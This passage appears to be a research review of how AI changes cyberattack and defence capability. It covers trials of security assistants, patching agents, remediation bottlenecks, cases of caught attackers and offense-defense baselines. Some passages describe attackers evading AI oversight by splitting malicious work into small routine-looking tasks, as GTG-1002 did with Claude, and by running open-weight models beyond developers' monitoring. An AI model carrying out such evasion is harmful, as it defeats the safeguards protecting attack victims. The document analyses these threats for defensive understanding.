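The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested a different vendor's product, Dropzone AI's agent for investigating security alerts. The alliance is a non-profit industry body. Dropzone is a corporate member and supported the project, but the alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content. In July and August 2025, the alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security operations to work with or without the agent. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

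People with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. The control group had conventional monitoring tools from Amazon and Microsoft, so this looks like a fair comparison with how many analysts worked at the time.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The alliance reports that the AI group was 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% with AI against 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% against 81% on the second, which are relative gains of only about 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes the larger figures as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so the two sets of numbers probably measure different things. A security manager who read only the larger figures could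 easily overestimate how much AI improves accuracy.

### Novices gained accuracy, and everyone gained speed

Microsoft's first trials, now almost three years old, are still useful because they gave novices and professionals the same test. Edelman, Bono and colleagues recruited 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals over the following months (*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, 2024). Half of each group had Microsoft's security assistant, Copilot. All participants answered questions about two simulated attacks, analysed malicious scripts and wrote an incident summary.

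Copilot raised the novices' average score by 35%, from 7.15 to 9.67 out of 15, and the professionals' by 7%, from 9.07 to 9.74. Novices with Copilot scored slightly higher than professionals without it. In the reverse-engineering study, novices with AI also caught up with experts. At equal accuracy, however, Copilot saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%, so measuring only speed would have suggested that it helped both groups almost equally.

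Professionals may gain even less in their actual jobs. Edelman and colleagues gave all the professionals a standard Microsoft security program but none of their other usual tools, which probably lowered the control group's scores. On one short task, professionals were 26% slower with Copilot, which often took more than 20 seconds to open.

The incident summary scores show the limits of automated marking. An AI grader counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. Novices averaged 10.6 with Copilot and 5.9 without it, while professionals averaged 7.0 and 4.7. The novices' higher scores seem more likely to reflect longer summaries than better ones. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary, and the grader did not check for false claims.

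Two later Microsoft trials tested people whose jobs are only partly about security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) covered general IT staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent that helps administrators manage the rules for who may log in to what.

| Participants | Seller of the tool | Who ran the trial | Improvement in accuracy | Reduction in time |
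|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 security novices | Microsoft | Microsoft | 35% | 26% |
| 147 security professionals | Microsoft | Microsoft | 7% | 23% |
| IT administrators | Microsoft | Microsoft | 35% | 30% |
| 162 identity administrators | Microsoft | Microsoft | 48% | 43% |
| 148 alert investigators | Dropzone AI | Cloud Security Alliance | 22–29% (headline) | 45–61% |
| 167 phishing analysts | Microsoft | Microsoft | 48–77% (F1) | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many catches per minute |

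The gains are larger in the later trials. Better tools could explain this, but the tasks also changed, and the later tools are specialised agents tested on the jobs they were built for. None of these trials included models from late 2026, so they may well understate what defenders could gain now.

### Results outside the laboratory

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of about 95,500 real incidents. In the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. There was no significant difference in the first two months, perhaps because staff were still learning to use the tool.

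The published standard error implies a 95% range from almost no reduction to about 51%. The study was not a randomised trial, so some of the reduction may have other causes, such as analysts hired with the same budget increase that paid for Copilot. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, add that the organisations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy Copilot, so the figure would overstate the benefit to everyone else.

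This study measures time from when an analyst opens an incident, so it leaves out the time an alert spends waiting for an analyst. It also excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. An attacker benefits from every hour before the response, including the hours the study doesn't count.

Practitioners' own accounts are mixed. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 forum posts about AI in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Many posters said AI saved them time, but they also complained about unreliable output and having to check it. They rarely let AI handle a threat from start to finish. Posters on such forums tend to be more interested in new technology than their colleagues, so typical use was probably even lower.

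### Does AI help people write patches that work?

The evidence on human patching is very thin. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) designed a crossover trial in which about 60 freelance developers would repair flawed programs. The researchers have published the design and a pilot with eight PhD students, but there seem to be no results from the freelancers yet.

Each of the eight students tried to repair two programs with AI and two without. Attempts took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without it. Eight of the 16 AI-assisted patches were secure, compared with seven of the 16 unaided ones. With so few students, these differences are far too small to show whether AI helped. The students used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by then, and they ran out of time in 12 of the 32 attempts.

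The study's design is better than its pilot data. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like, but a hidden set checks whether slightly different attacks still work. Biolo and colleagues expect AI to produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. The pilot had only two fake fixes, both from people working without AI, which is again too small a number to support a conclusion.

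AI agents that write patches on their own have the same problem. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had agents exploit and repair the same 209 publicly known flaws.

| Agent's model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. A defender who switched from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 for repairs would have gained almost nothing.

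A repair counted as a success in this comparison if it stopped the known exploit. In a separate experiment on software with non-public flaws, Heldt and colleagues kept attacking after an agent had stopped the first exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%). The intervals overlap in what they test and include unfinished work, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches. The result is still a good reason to test a patch against more than the attack that prompted it.

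### Why an analyst's gain is not an organisation's gain

Before a newly found flaw stops being dangerous, somebody has to confirm it, write or obtain a fix, test that the fix doesn't break anything, and install it. Different people often do these steps, and each step has its own capacity, so speeding up one may only lengthen the queue at the next.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used leading AI models to scan their public code. They identified 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. The agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each real flaw still had to go through the usual patching process, but departments fixed all the critical weaknesses. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the 407 findings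 ordinary scanning tools would also have produced.

Suppose one new flaw appears in a company's systems every day. Staff take 5 days to confirm each one and 10 days to prepare and test the fix. The fix then waits 45 days to be installed, because the company updates its important systems only every few months. The average number of open flaws is the number that appear per day times the average number of days each stays open.

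| Invented example | Confirm | Prepare and test | Install | Open flaws on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 days | 10 days | 45 days | 60 |
| Confirmation five times as fast | 1 day | 10 days | 45 days | 56 |
| Installation twice as fast | 5 days | 10 days | 22.5 days | 37.5 |

A fivefold gain for the analysts reduces the company's exposure by about 7%. Even instant confirmation would leave 55 open flaws. Doubling the speed of installation, which may not need AI, would help more than five times as much.

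AI can also find more flaws than the company can fix. If staff can install seven fixes a week and AI finds ten flaws, the backlog grows by three a week, or 156 in a year. Knowing about these flaws doesn't leave the company worse off, since they already existed, but it doesn't help much until somebody fixes them.

Better confirmation helps much more if it changes which flaws the company fixes first. If analysts can pick out the few flaws that attackers are likely to use, and the company installs the fixes for them in 5 days rather than 45, each of these flaws stays open for 16 days instead of 60. To do this, the company needs a way to install urgent fixes early.

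An organisation can also gain *more* than its analysts do, if the analysts are the bottleneck. In a standard model of a queue with one analyst and randomly timed alerts, the average time from an alert's arrival to its resolution is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours, where *λ* alerts arrive per hour and the analyst can handle *μ* per hour. If the analyst can handle 10 an hour and 9.5 arrive, the average is two hours, nearly all of it waiting time. If AI raises the analyst's capacity by 30%, to 13 an hour, the average falls to 17 minutes. This situation may be common, since Bono, Grana and Xu cite an industry estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved.

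The same analyst uplift could help one organisation a great deal and another hardly at all, and a trial that measures only the analyst cannot show this difference.

### Organisations that have no AI of their own

All of these trials assume that the defender has the AI and somebody to use it. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this assumption is wrong for trailing-edge organisations, which have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

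Murphy and Stone think such organisations have survived so far mainly because attackers have been too busy. There are many more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, and an attack is worth launching only if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker gains from a success and *c* is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of prison. Suppose that an attack on a small manufacturer has a 5% chance of earning $40,000. It is worth $2,000 on average, so a criminal whose time and tools cost $5,000 per attempt will leave the manufacturer alone. If an agent brings the cost down to $200, the attack becomes profitable without any change in the manufacturer's defences. AI may also reduce the risk of prison, because investigators identify attackers partly by their habits and reused code.

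The other half of the argument is about speed. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an early model by today's standards, to turn several published descriptions of serious flaws into working attacks within hours. An organisation that takes two months to install fixes would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

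In principle AI could help these organisations too, for example by keeping an inventory of their systems, but somebody has to fit the tool to each organisation's unusual mixture of old software. In March 2017 Equifax, the American credit agency, installed an important fix on most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed for 76 days and took the records of about 148 million people. AI might have found the application, but Equifax's own auditors had told the company years earlier to keep a better inventory, and it hadn't done so. Equifax lacked follow-through more than technology, and buying an AI tool doesn't remove institutional constraints of this kind, which the NCSC also stresses.

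### Protection through suppliers

The best reply to Murphy and Stone is that a trailing-edge organisation can benefit from AI without using it. If its software makers use AI to find and fix flaws, it benefits along with every other customer. If it rents its email and accounting software over the internet, the provider installs the fixes. The organisation can also pay a specialist firm to watch its network.

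Some of these specialist firms were already using AI in 2023. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain suspicious commands or improve their writing, and a few enthusiasts sent many of the queries. The study did not measure whether eSentire's clients became safer, but those clients could have benefited without knowing that the analysts used AI.

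Murphy and Stone accept that fixes from suppliers help, but they argue that writing fixes was never the main bottleneck. Google's team of flaw-hunters reports that software makers fixed 96.9% of its discoveries before its disclosure deadline. The delay comes afterwards, when users have to install the fixes. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, but the attack still spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Suppliers can be slow as well. After Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was discovered in 2014, makers of industrial equipment and network devices had to rebuild and test their own products before customers could update. This took weeks, and some makers had already gone out of business.

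Suppliers' AI helps customers much more when the supplier can update the software itself than when the customer has to install the update. An organisation's size is a poor guide to which kind of software it uses. A ten-person design studio that rents all its software may be safer than Equifax was in 2017, even with Equifax's security department. Hospitals, town councils and factories with old equipment seem likely to get the least from their suppliers' AI.

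Even a company with very good suppliers might suffer more break-ins if the number of attacks rises. Suppose suppliers remove 70% of the weaknesses that attackers use to get into a company, and break-ins are proportional to the remaining weaknesses times the number of attempts. If attackers try four times as often, the company suffers 1.2 times as many break-ins as before (0.3 × 4). Murphy and Stone give good reasons to expect more attempts, but they don't estimate how many.

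### Defenders in biology

The uplift literature covered by these studies includes no comparable trial of people who develop vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests. The human trials that Gupta and colleagues compare with their own are about misuse, and so is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that discussions of CBRN uplift tend to focus on harmful actors. Medical researchers may have run relevant trials without calling them uplift studies. Results from novices would be a poor substitute, because vaccine developers are trained scientists with equipment and colleagues. A trial of vaccine developers would also face an extreme form of the bottleneck problem, since a team that designs a vaccine in half the time still has to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it.

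## What do criminals and state hackers caught using AI show?

Skilled attackers do not volunteer for trials, so the most direct evidence about them comes from those who get caught. Their cases show what some attackers can do with AI and which tasks they choose to give it. The cases are much weaker evidence of uplift, because they show at most how well an attacker did with AI, and hardly ever how well the same attacker would have done without it.

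The evidence is also split between AI companies and the investigators who respond to break-ins. The companies see what help an attacker asked for, but often not whether the attack worked. The investigators see the damage, but may have to guess how much AI contributed to it.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques. It left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify.

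Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to write malware, and only 6.5% used it for "lateral movement" (getting from one machine to another inside a network). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) emphasises a shift from using AI to enter networks to using it inside them. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle", and the later stages of an attack made up a small share of the activity all year.

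The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher changed much more, from 33.5% to 56.1%. If each half of the year had about 416 accounts, the margin of error on this increase would be about 7 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

Better detection is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues say it may have contributed. But it would explain the whole increase only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to lower-risk ones. That is a big change for six months, so some of the increase is probably real. The same comparison will be harder next year, because Anthropic has since updated its detection to look for the highest-risk actors.

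The risk score doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out what the attacker could have done without Claude. A professional who asks Claude to do something they have often done by hand could score as high as a beginner who could never have done it alone. The score adds up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The researchers add these points instead of multiplying them so that an account with no known victim can still get a high score, and they say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

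### Skill is a poor guide to danger

Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak guide. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. What set the highest-risk attackers apart was that they used AI for work inside a victim's network, and that some of them built systems in which AI carried out one stage of an attack after another. (The finding about work inside networks may be partly circular, since the scoring appears to give such work a lot of weight.)

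Anthropic concludes that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers are no longer as effective. The study supports the claim that these methods work badly now, but it cannot show that they used to work better, because everyone in it used AI. The correlation may also be low for statistical reasons. Investigators have to infer skill from account activity, and errors in those estimates weaken the correlation. The most skilled attackers may have avoided getting caught, which would narrow the range of skill in the sample.

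Even so, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who sorts attackers into tiers by watching what they do. Suppose that without AI, 100 unskilled attackers succeed 2% of the time and ten skilled attackers succeed 60% of the time. AI raises the skilled attackers' success rate to 70%. It raises the rate to 40% for 20 of the unskilled attackers, who now look like professionals, and to only 3% for the other 80.

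| How the analyst sorts attackers (invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled before AI | 2% | 10.4% | 8.4 points |
| Skilled before AI | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Looks unskilled now | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Looks skilled now | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

Every attacker improved, but an analyst who groups them by how skilled they look now would conclude that AI barely helps amateurs and makes professionals worse. This happens because the 20 amateurs who gained the most have moved into the upper group and lowered its average.

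RAND's OC tiers avoid some of this problem because they also include money, time and staff. But if one person with agents can do the work of ten professionals, an investigator who sees only the attack might still label it OC3. To measure uplift, researchers need to assign the tier by what the attacker had before getting AI, such as trained colleagues, money, a valid login or state protection. These are much harder to observe than the attack.

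### Do poorer attackers now have the reach of a state?

In September 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by the company's threat intelligence group, described attackers who had moved from asking chatbots for help to giving AI agents whole parts of an attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* makes a narrower claim in its text than in its headline. The text describes attackers operating at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups, such as those with links to states, and scale is only one of a state's advantages.

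The main evidence is one criminal case from the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker, apparently seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents from there to collect thousands of other people's login credentials in less than six hours, with little human involvement.

This would be a striking example of low-skill uplift if the attacker had been unskilled, but nobody seems to have shown that. Neither SiliconANGLE nor ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) describes what the attacker could do before having AI. SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had already compromised several widely used sources of open-source software and written its own malware. SiliconANGLE discusses TeamPCP but doesn't name it as the attacker.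 If SecurityWeek is right, the attacker was an already capable group that got faster with AI.

The uplift here also depends on what tools the criminal would have without AI. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the campaign was significant for its speed and independence, not for any new hacking technique. Gizmodo quotes Google acknowledging that attackers have long used scripts to automate their work. A fair comparison would therefore be with a criminal who has good scripts, and the uplift would presumably be smaller than in a comparison with one who does everything by hand.

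The evidence that AI is helping unskilled criminals as a class is less detailed but probably more relevant. Google reported in 2025 that a growing underground market in AI tools had made it easier for less sophisticated, poorly resourced attackers to get started. In the second half of their study, Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skill accounts using Claude during live operations, not only to prepare for them. Neither source gives a success rate.

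As of September, Google had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws from start to finish without human help. In November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) reported that attackers were using autonomous systems to study software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it. These flaws are known and have fixes available, so this does not contradict Google's September statement. The new attacks mainly threaten organisations that are slow to install updates, as Murphy and Stone feared.

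Mancini (2026), reporting on the announcement for The Hill, quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that the attacks exploit unfixed problems faster and at greater scale, without "groundbreaking methods". The announcement also promoted Google's own AI security products. Google therefore benefits if customers are alarmed, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

### What state hackers could already do

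In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. According to the trade publication MSSP Alert, AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This is probably an overestimate, because somebody also had to build the system, and AI may have done work that a human team would have skipped. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* notes that the group reached a scale typical of state campaigns with minimal direct involvement. Since this was a state campaign, AI probably saved labour rather than increased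 its scale.

The belief that GTG-1002 was already capable is mostly an inference from its state sponsorship, since states usually employ trained people. The group's techniques do not settle the matter. It received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk.

There is much better evidence of what another suspected Chinese group, UNC6508, could do without AI. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes an earlier Google investigation that traced the group's attacks on North American research institutions back to 2023. The group had written custom malware, reached an administrator's account and stayed undetected in some networks for more than a year. Google now suspects it of running an AI model on its victims' computers. The group was plainly skilled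 before this, and nobody has published evidence that the AI made its spying more successful.

A campaign in October 2026 has the opposite gap. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* (Sabin, 2026) reports a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that a China-linked group called Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, or about 18 a day, though not all of the attacks necessarily worked. The group used an AI-powered tool called Artex. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, tried the tool and found that it looked for weaknesses in websites far faster than a person could. His test roughly compares the tool with a human, but it covers only one step of an attack and doesn't show how many organisations Vapor Panda could have targeted before it had the tool.

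GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda show what states can do with AI, and UNC6508's history shows what one state could do before. Measuring uplift would require both kinds of evidence for the same group.

### Who gets caught

Each AI company mostly sees its own users. Vapor Panda combined DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with a commercial model from another company, so neither developer would necessarily have seen the whole operation. A company that bans an attacker also doesn't know whether the attacker gave up or moved to a competitor.

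Careful attackers are harder to catch, which distorts any comparison between tiers. Suppose that 1,000 amateurs and 100 professionals misuse a model, and the company catches half of the amateurs but only 5% of the professionals. Professionals make up 9% of the attackers but only 1% of the accounts it catches. The company would underestimate how many professionals use AI, and the few it caught might be unusually careless. Careful attackers can be hard to catch even when a model is closely monitored. GTG-1002 hid its malicious purpose from Claude by giving it small tasks that looked like routine technical work.

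An attacker who runs an open-weight model can avoid the developer's monitoring, as UNC6508 is suspected of doing. If the model runs on the victim's hardware, the victim might notice the unexplained computing, but an attacker who uses their own hardware avoids that risk too. As open-weight models improve, attackers have more reason to switch to them, and reports of misuse from the big AI companies could fall while actual misuse rises.

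There is also no comparison group. Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, researchers can no longer compare attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't. They could compare a group with its own past, but its targets, staff and other tools will have changed as well. Google's reports allow a rough version of this comparison. *AI risk and resilience* says that in early 2025 state hackers used AI mostly to be more productive and largely failed to gain new offensive capabilities. Attackers' use of AI had changed a lot by late 2026, but that change doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

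A fast or very large attack doesn't prove that the attackers used AI either. Sabin also describes hackers who tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores in one night. Some people suspect Russia or Iran, and there is no clear evidence that the hackers used AI.

### Whether attackers bother to use AI

Despite these biases, observed misuse is good evidence about adoption, which trials cannot measure because the researchers decide who gets the AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that adoption matters as well as capability. The risk from an AI capability depends on how often attackers use it and how much damage they do with it, and a benchmark score is only partial evidence of how often they will use it.

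A weaker AI tool can increase successful attacks more than a stronger one if many more attackers use it. Suppose one tool makes attacks five times as likely to succeed but only 2% of attackers use it, while another makes them 1.3 times as likely to succeed and 80% use it. If the attackers are otherwise alike, the first tool increases the total number of successful attacks by 8% and the second by 24%.

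Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defences. These reasons vary by actor. Criminals care about cost, and both criminals and states may want to attack more victims. Needing little expertise matters most to inexperienced opportunists.

Phishing is their main example of a capability that seemed to matter less than expected. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models can write fluent phishing emails cheaply. An industry group that counts phishing attacks did see a sudden fall after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. They also cite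 an argument that some scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a trial of how persuasive AI makes an email might measure something these scammers don't want.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three chatbots of the time on 100 realistic requests for help with parts of an attack. The chatbots complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk only moderate, because the help was useful mainly to people who already had some skill, and it didn't cut their costs much or let them attack many more victims.

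That judgement is out of date. They warned that the risk would grow if agents became easy to use or capable open-weight models appeared, and both have happened. Four fifths of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude Code. The framework's predictions about cost and scale, however, fit the attacks of 2026 quite well.

Critics of this approach reply that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as early warnings. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete but say researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. The critics have a good point about timing. Phishing in 2023 might have stayed flat because criminals were slow to change their habits, a possibility Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. Adoption data records only what attackers have already started doing, so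 a company that waited for it before adding safeguards would usually act too late.

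## Which baselines make attackers' and defenders' gains comparable?

In RAND's hacking trial, AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points. In Microsoft's trial, Copilot saved security professionals 23% of their time. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one measures completion and the other measures time. The participants also differed in skill, and RAND's novices had models from August 2025, while Microsoft's professionals had an assistant from around the start of 2024. The tool baselines differed as well, since Microsoft's professionals worked without most of their usual software.

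Ranking teams by speed can give a different result from ranking them by success, even among attackers alone or defenders alone. Pogorelec reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) that AI-assisted teams on Hack The Box were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

The number of attacks that a defender's extra speed prevents also depends on how long the attack and the response take. Suppose an attacker needs six hours to reach a company's customer records, and the security team needs seven hours to notice and remove them. A 23% time saving cuts the response to 5.4 hours, which is fast enough to protect the records. If the team had needed ten hours, the same saving would cut the response to 7.7 hours, which is still too slow. And if the attacker also gets AI and works 2.2 times as fast, like the novices in RAND's trial, the attack takes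 2.7 hours and both teams are too slow. Because the value of the defender's gain depends on the attacker's gain, measuring the two separately and combining them afterwards is unreliable.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by matching the two sides on skill or budget, or by pairing attackers with the defenders they actually face. They could also score both sides by one shared outcome, such as whether the attack succeeds.

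### Equal skill

Matching attackers and defenders by skill makes the most sense when the question is whether AI is better at the work of attacking or the work of defending. The two take similar training. Slayton (2017) points out in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that one of the best ways to protect a system is to attack it yourself under controlled conditions. A researcher could therefore recruit people from a single pool and randomly assign them to attack or defend.

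With AI agents, attackers and defenders can be matched exactly. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 contests in which every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and another defending its own. The attacking agents broke into 28.3% of the machines, and the defending agents fixed at least one flaw on 54.3%.

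Defence looks almost twice as successful on those figures, which count a fix even if it took the machine's service offline or came after the break-in. Defenders fixed a flaw and kept the service fully available on only 23.9% of machines. On 15.2% they did both and the attacker never got in. Neither stricter rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

The two roles' results are hard to compare because success is defined separately for each. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, and defenders met the strictest standard on seven. On the other 26, neither succeeded. Those 26 could count as wins for defence, because the machines stayed safe, or as failures, because the defender may have done nothing useful. That choice affects the conclusion more than any measured difference between the roles.

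Equal skill also doesn't make attack and defence equally hard. Slayton argues that the balance between them depends on how complex each side's goals are and how well each side manages complex technology. Breaking into an office network can be easy, but secretly sabotaging a factory's machinery requires knowledge that its engineers may never have written down.

Outside of tests, attackers and defenders are probably seldom equally skilled. A ransomware gang may choose a clinic because nobody there is as skilled as the gang. A trial that matched the two sides on skill would remove the gap that made the clinic worth attacking.

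### Equal budgets

Budgets are easier to match than skill, now that attackers and defenders can buy the same agents at published prices. Military analysts have long compared offence and defence by spending. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour's $1 million of forces, they put the balance at 3 to 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, generalise this idea. They write the expected success of an attack as a function of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*:

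expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

An analyst can use this function to work out how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success. The analyst can also fix the ratio of spending, for example at 1 to 1, and work out how well the attacker does. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that both answers can change as budgets grow, so a single ratio may not describe the balance.

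Their model of the hunt for zero-days is a good example. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and closes *D*, both at random. The expected number left for the attacker to use is

zero-days = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, 9 again when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. Growth in both sides' abilities helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who eventually closes nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

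Equal uplift therefore doesn't cancel out. The next table applies their formula to three invented software makers, with AI doubling the number of flaws each party finds.

| Software maker (invented) | Flaws found by attacker and maker, without AI | Zero-days without AI | Zero-days when AI doubles both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 and 2 | 9.8 | 19.2 |
| Medium | 10 and 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Large | 10 and 50 | 5 | 0 |

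The same AI nearly doubles the small maker's problem and removes the large maker's.

The model makes simplifying assumptions, including that no new flaws appear and that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. If both sides ran similar AI tools, they would probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender. But the model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, which fits a company that runs its own software better than a trailing-edge organisation that hasn't installed the fix.

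A more basic weakness of budget matching is that it leaves out what each side stands to gain. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, puts the attackers' costs at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at tens of millions, so defence had the advantage on cost alone. But both sides seem to have valued the nuclear programme at roughly $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to stop because of the expense. Slayton therefore prefers to compare each side's benefit minus its cost.

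The costs are hard to estimate. Slayton calls the Stuxnet figures order-of-magnitude estimates, and Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions earlier work in which estimates of the cost of offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. Attackers can also spread a cost over many victims. A gang that spends $10,000 on a tool and uses it against 1,000 firms has spent $10 per firm, so it isn't obvious whether a firm with an "equal budget" should have $10 or $10,000.

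Matching budgets works best for two rivals who mainly fight each other and want roughly opposite things, such as two states' cyber agencies, and works badly for a gang and its thousand victims.

### Real opponents

A hospital director cares less about how AI affects a contest between equals than about how ransomware gangs with AI would fare against this hospital, with its four IT staff and old scanners. That question fits Slayton's argument that one can assess the offense-defense balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow for a "systemic" balance between typical or idealised members of a whole group, but using it still requires deciding who is typical.

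Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, goes further than most in separating the actors. He distinguishes six types of attacker (states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders) and five types of defender (national governments, critical infrastructure, large organisations, small and medium-sized organisations, and individuals), which makes 30 possible pairs. Lohn also varies how good the AI is and who can get it. At one extreme, a few organisations restrict access to the models, and at the other, anyone can run them. After reviewing nine standard arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole domain.

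A serious drawback of pairing real opponents is that AI can change the pairs, because attackers choose whom to strike. If AI makes banks much harder to rob, some gangs may move to clinics. A study of gangs against banks would then record a success for defence while clinics' losses rose. Past incidents are only a partial guide to who attacks whom, because many companies and states keep successful breaches secret.

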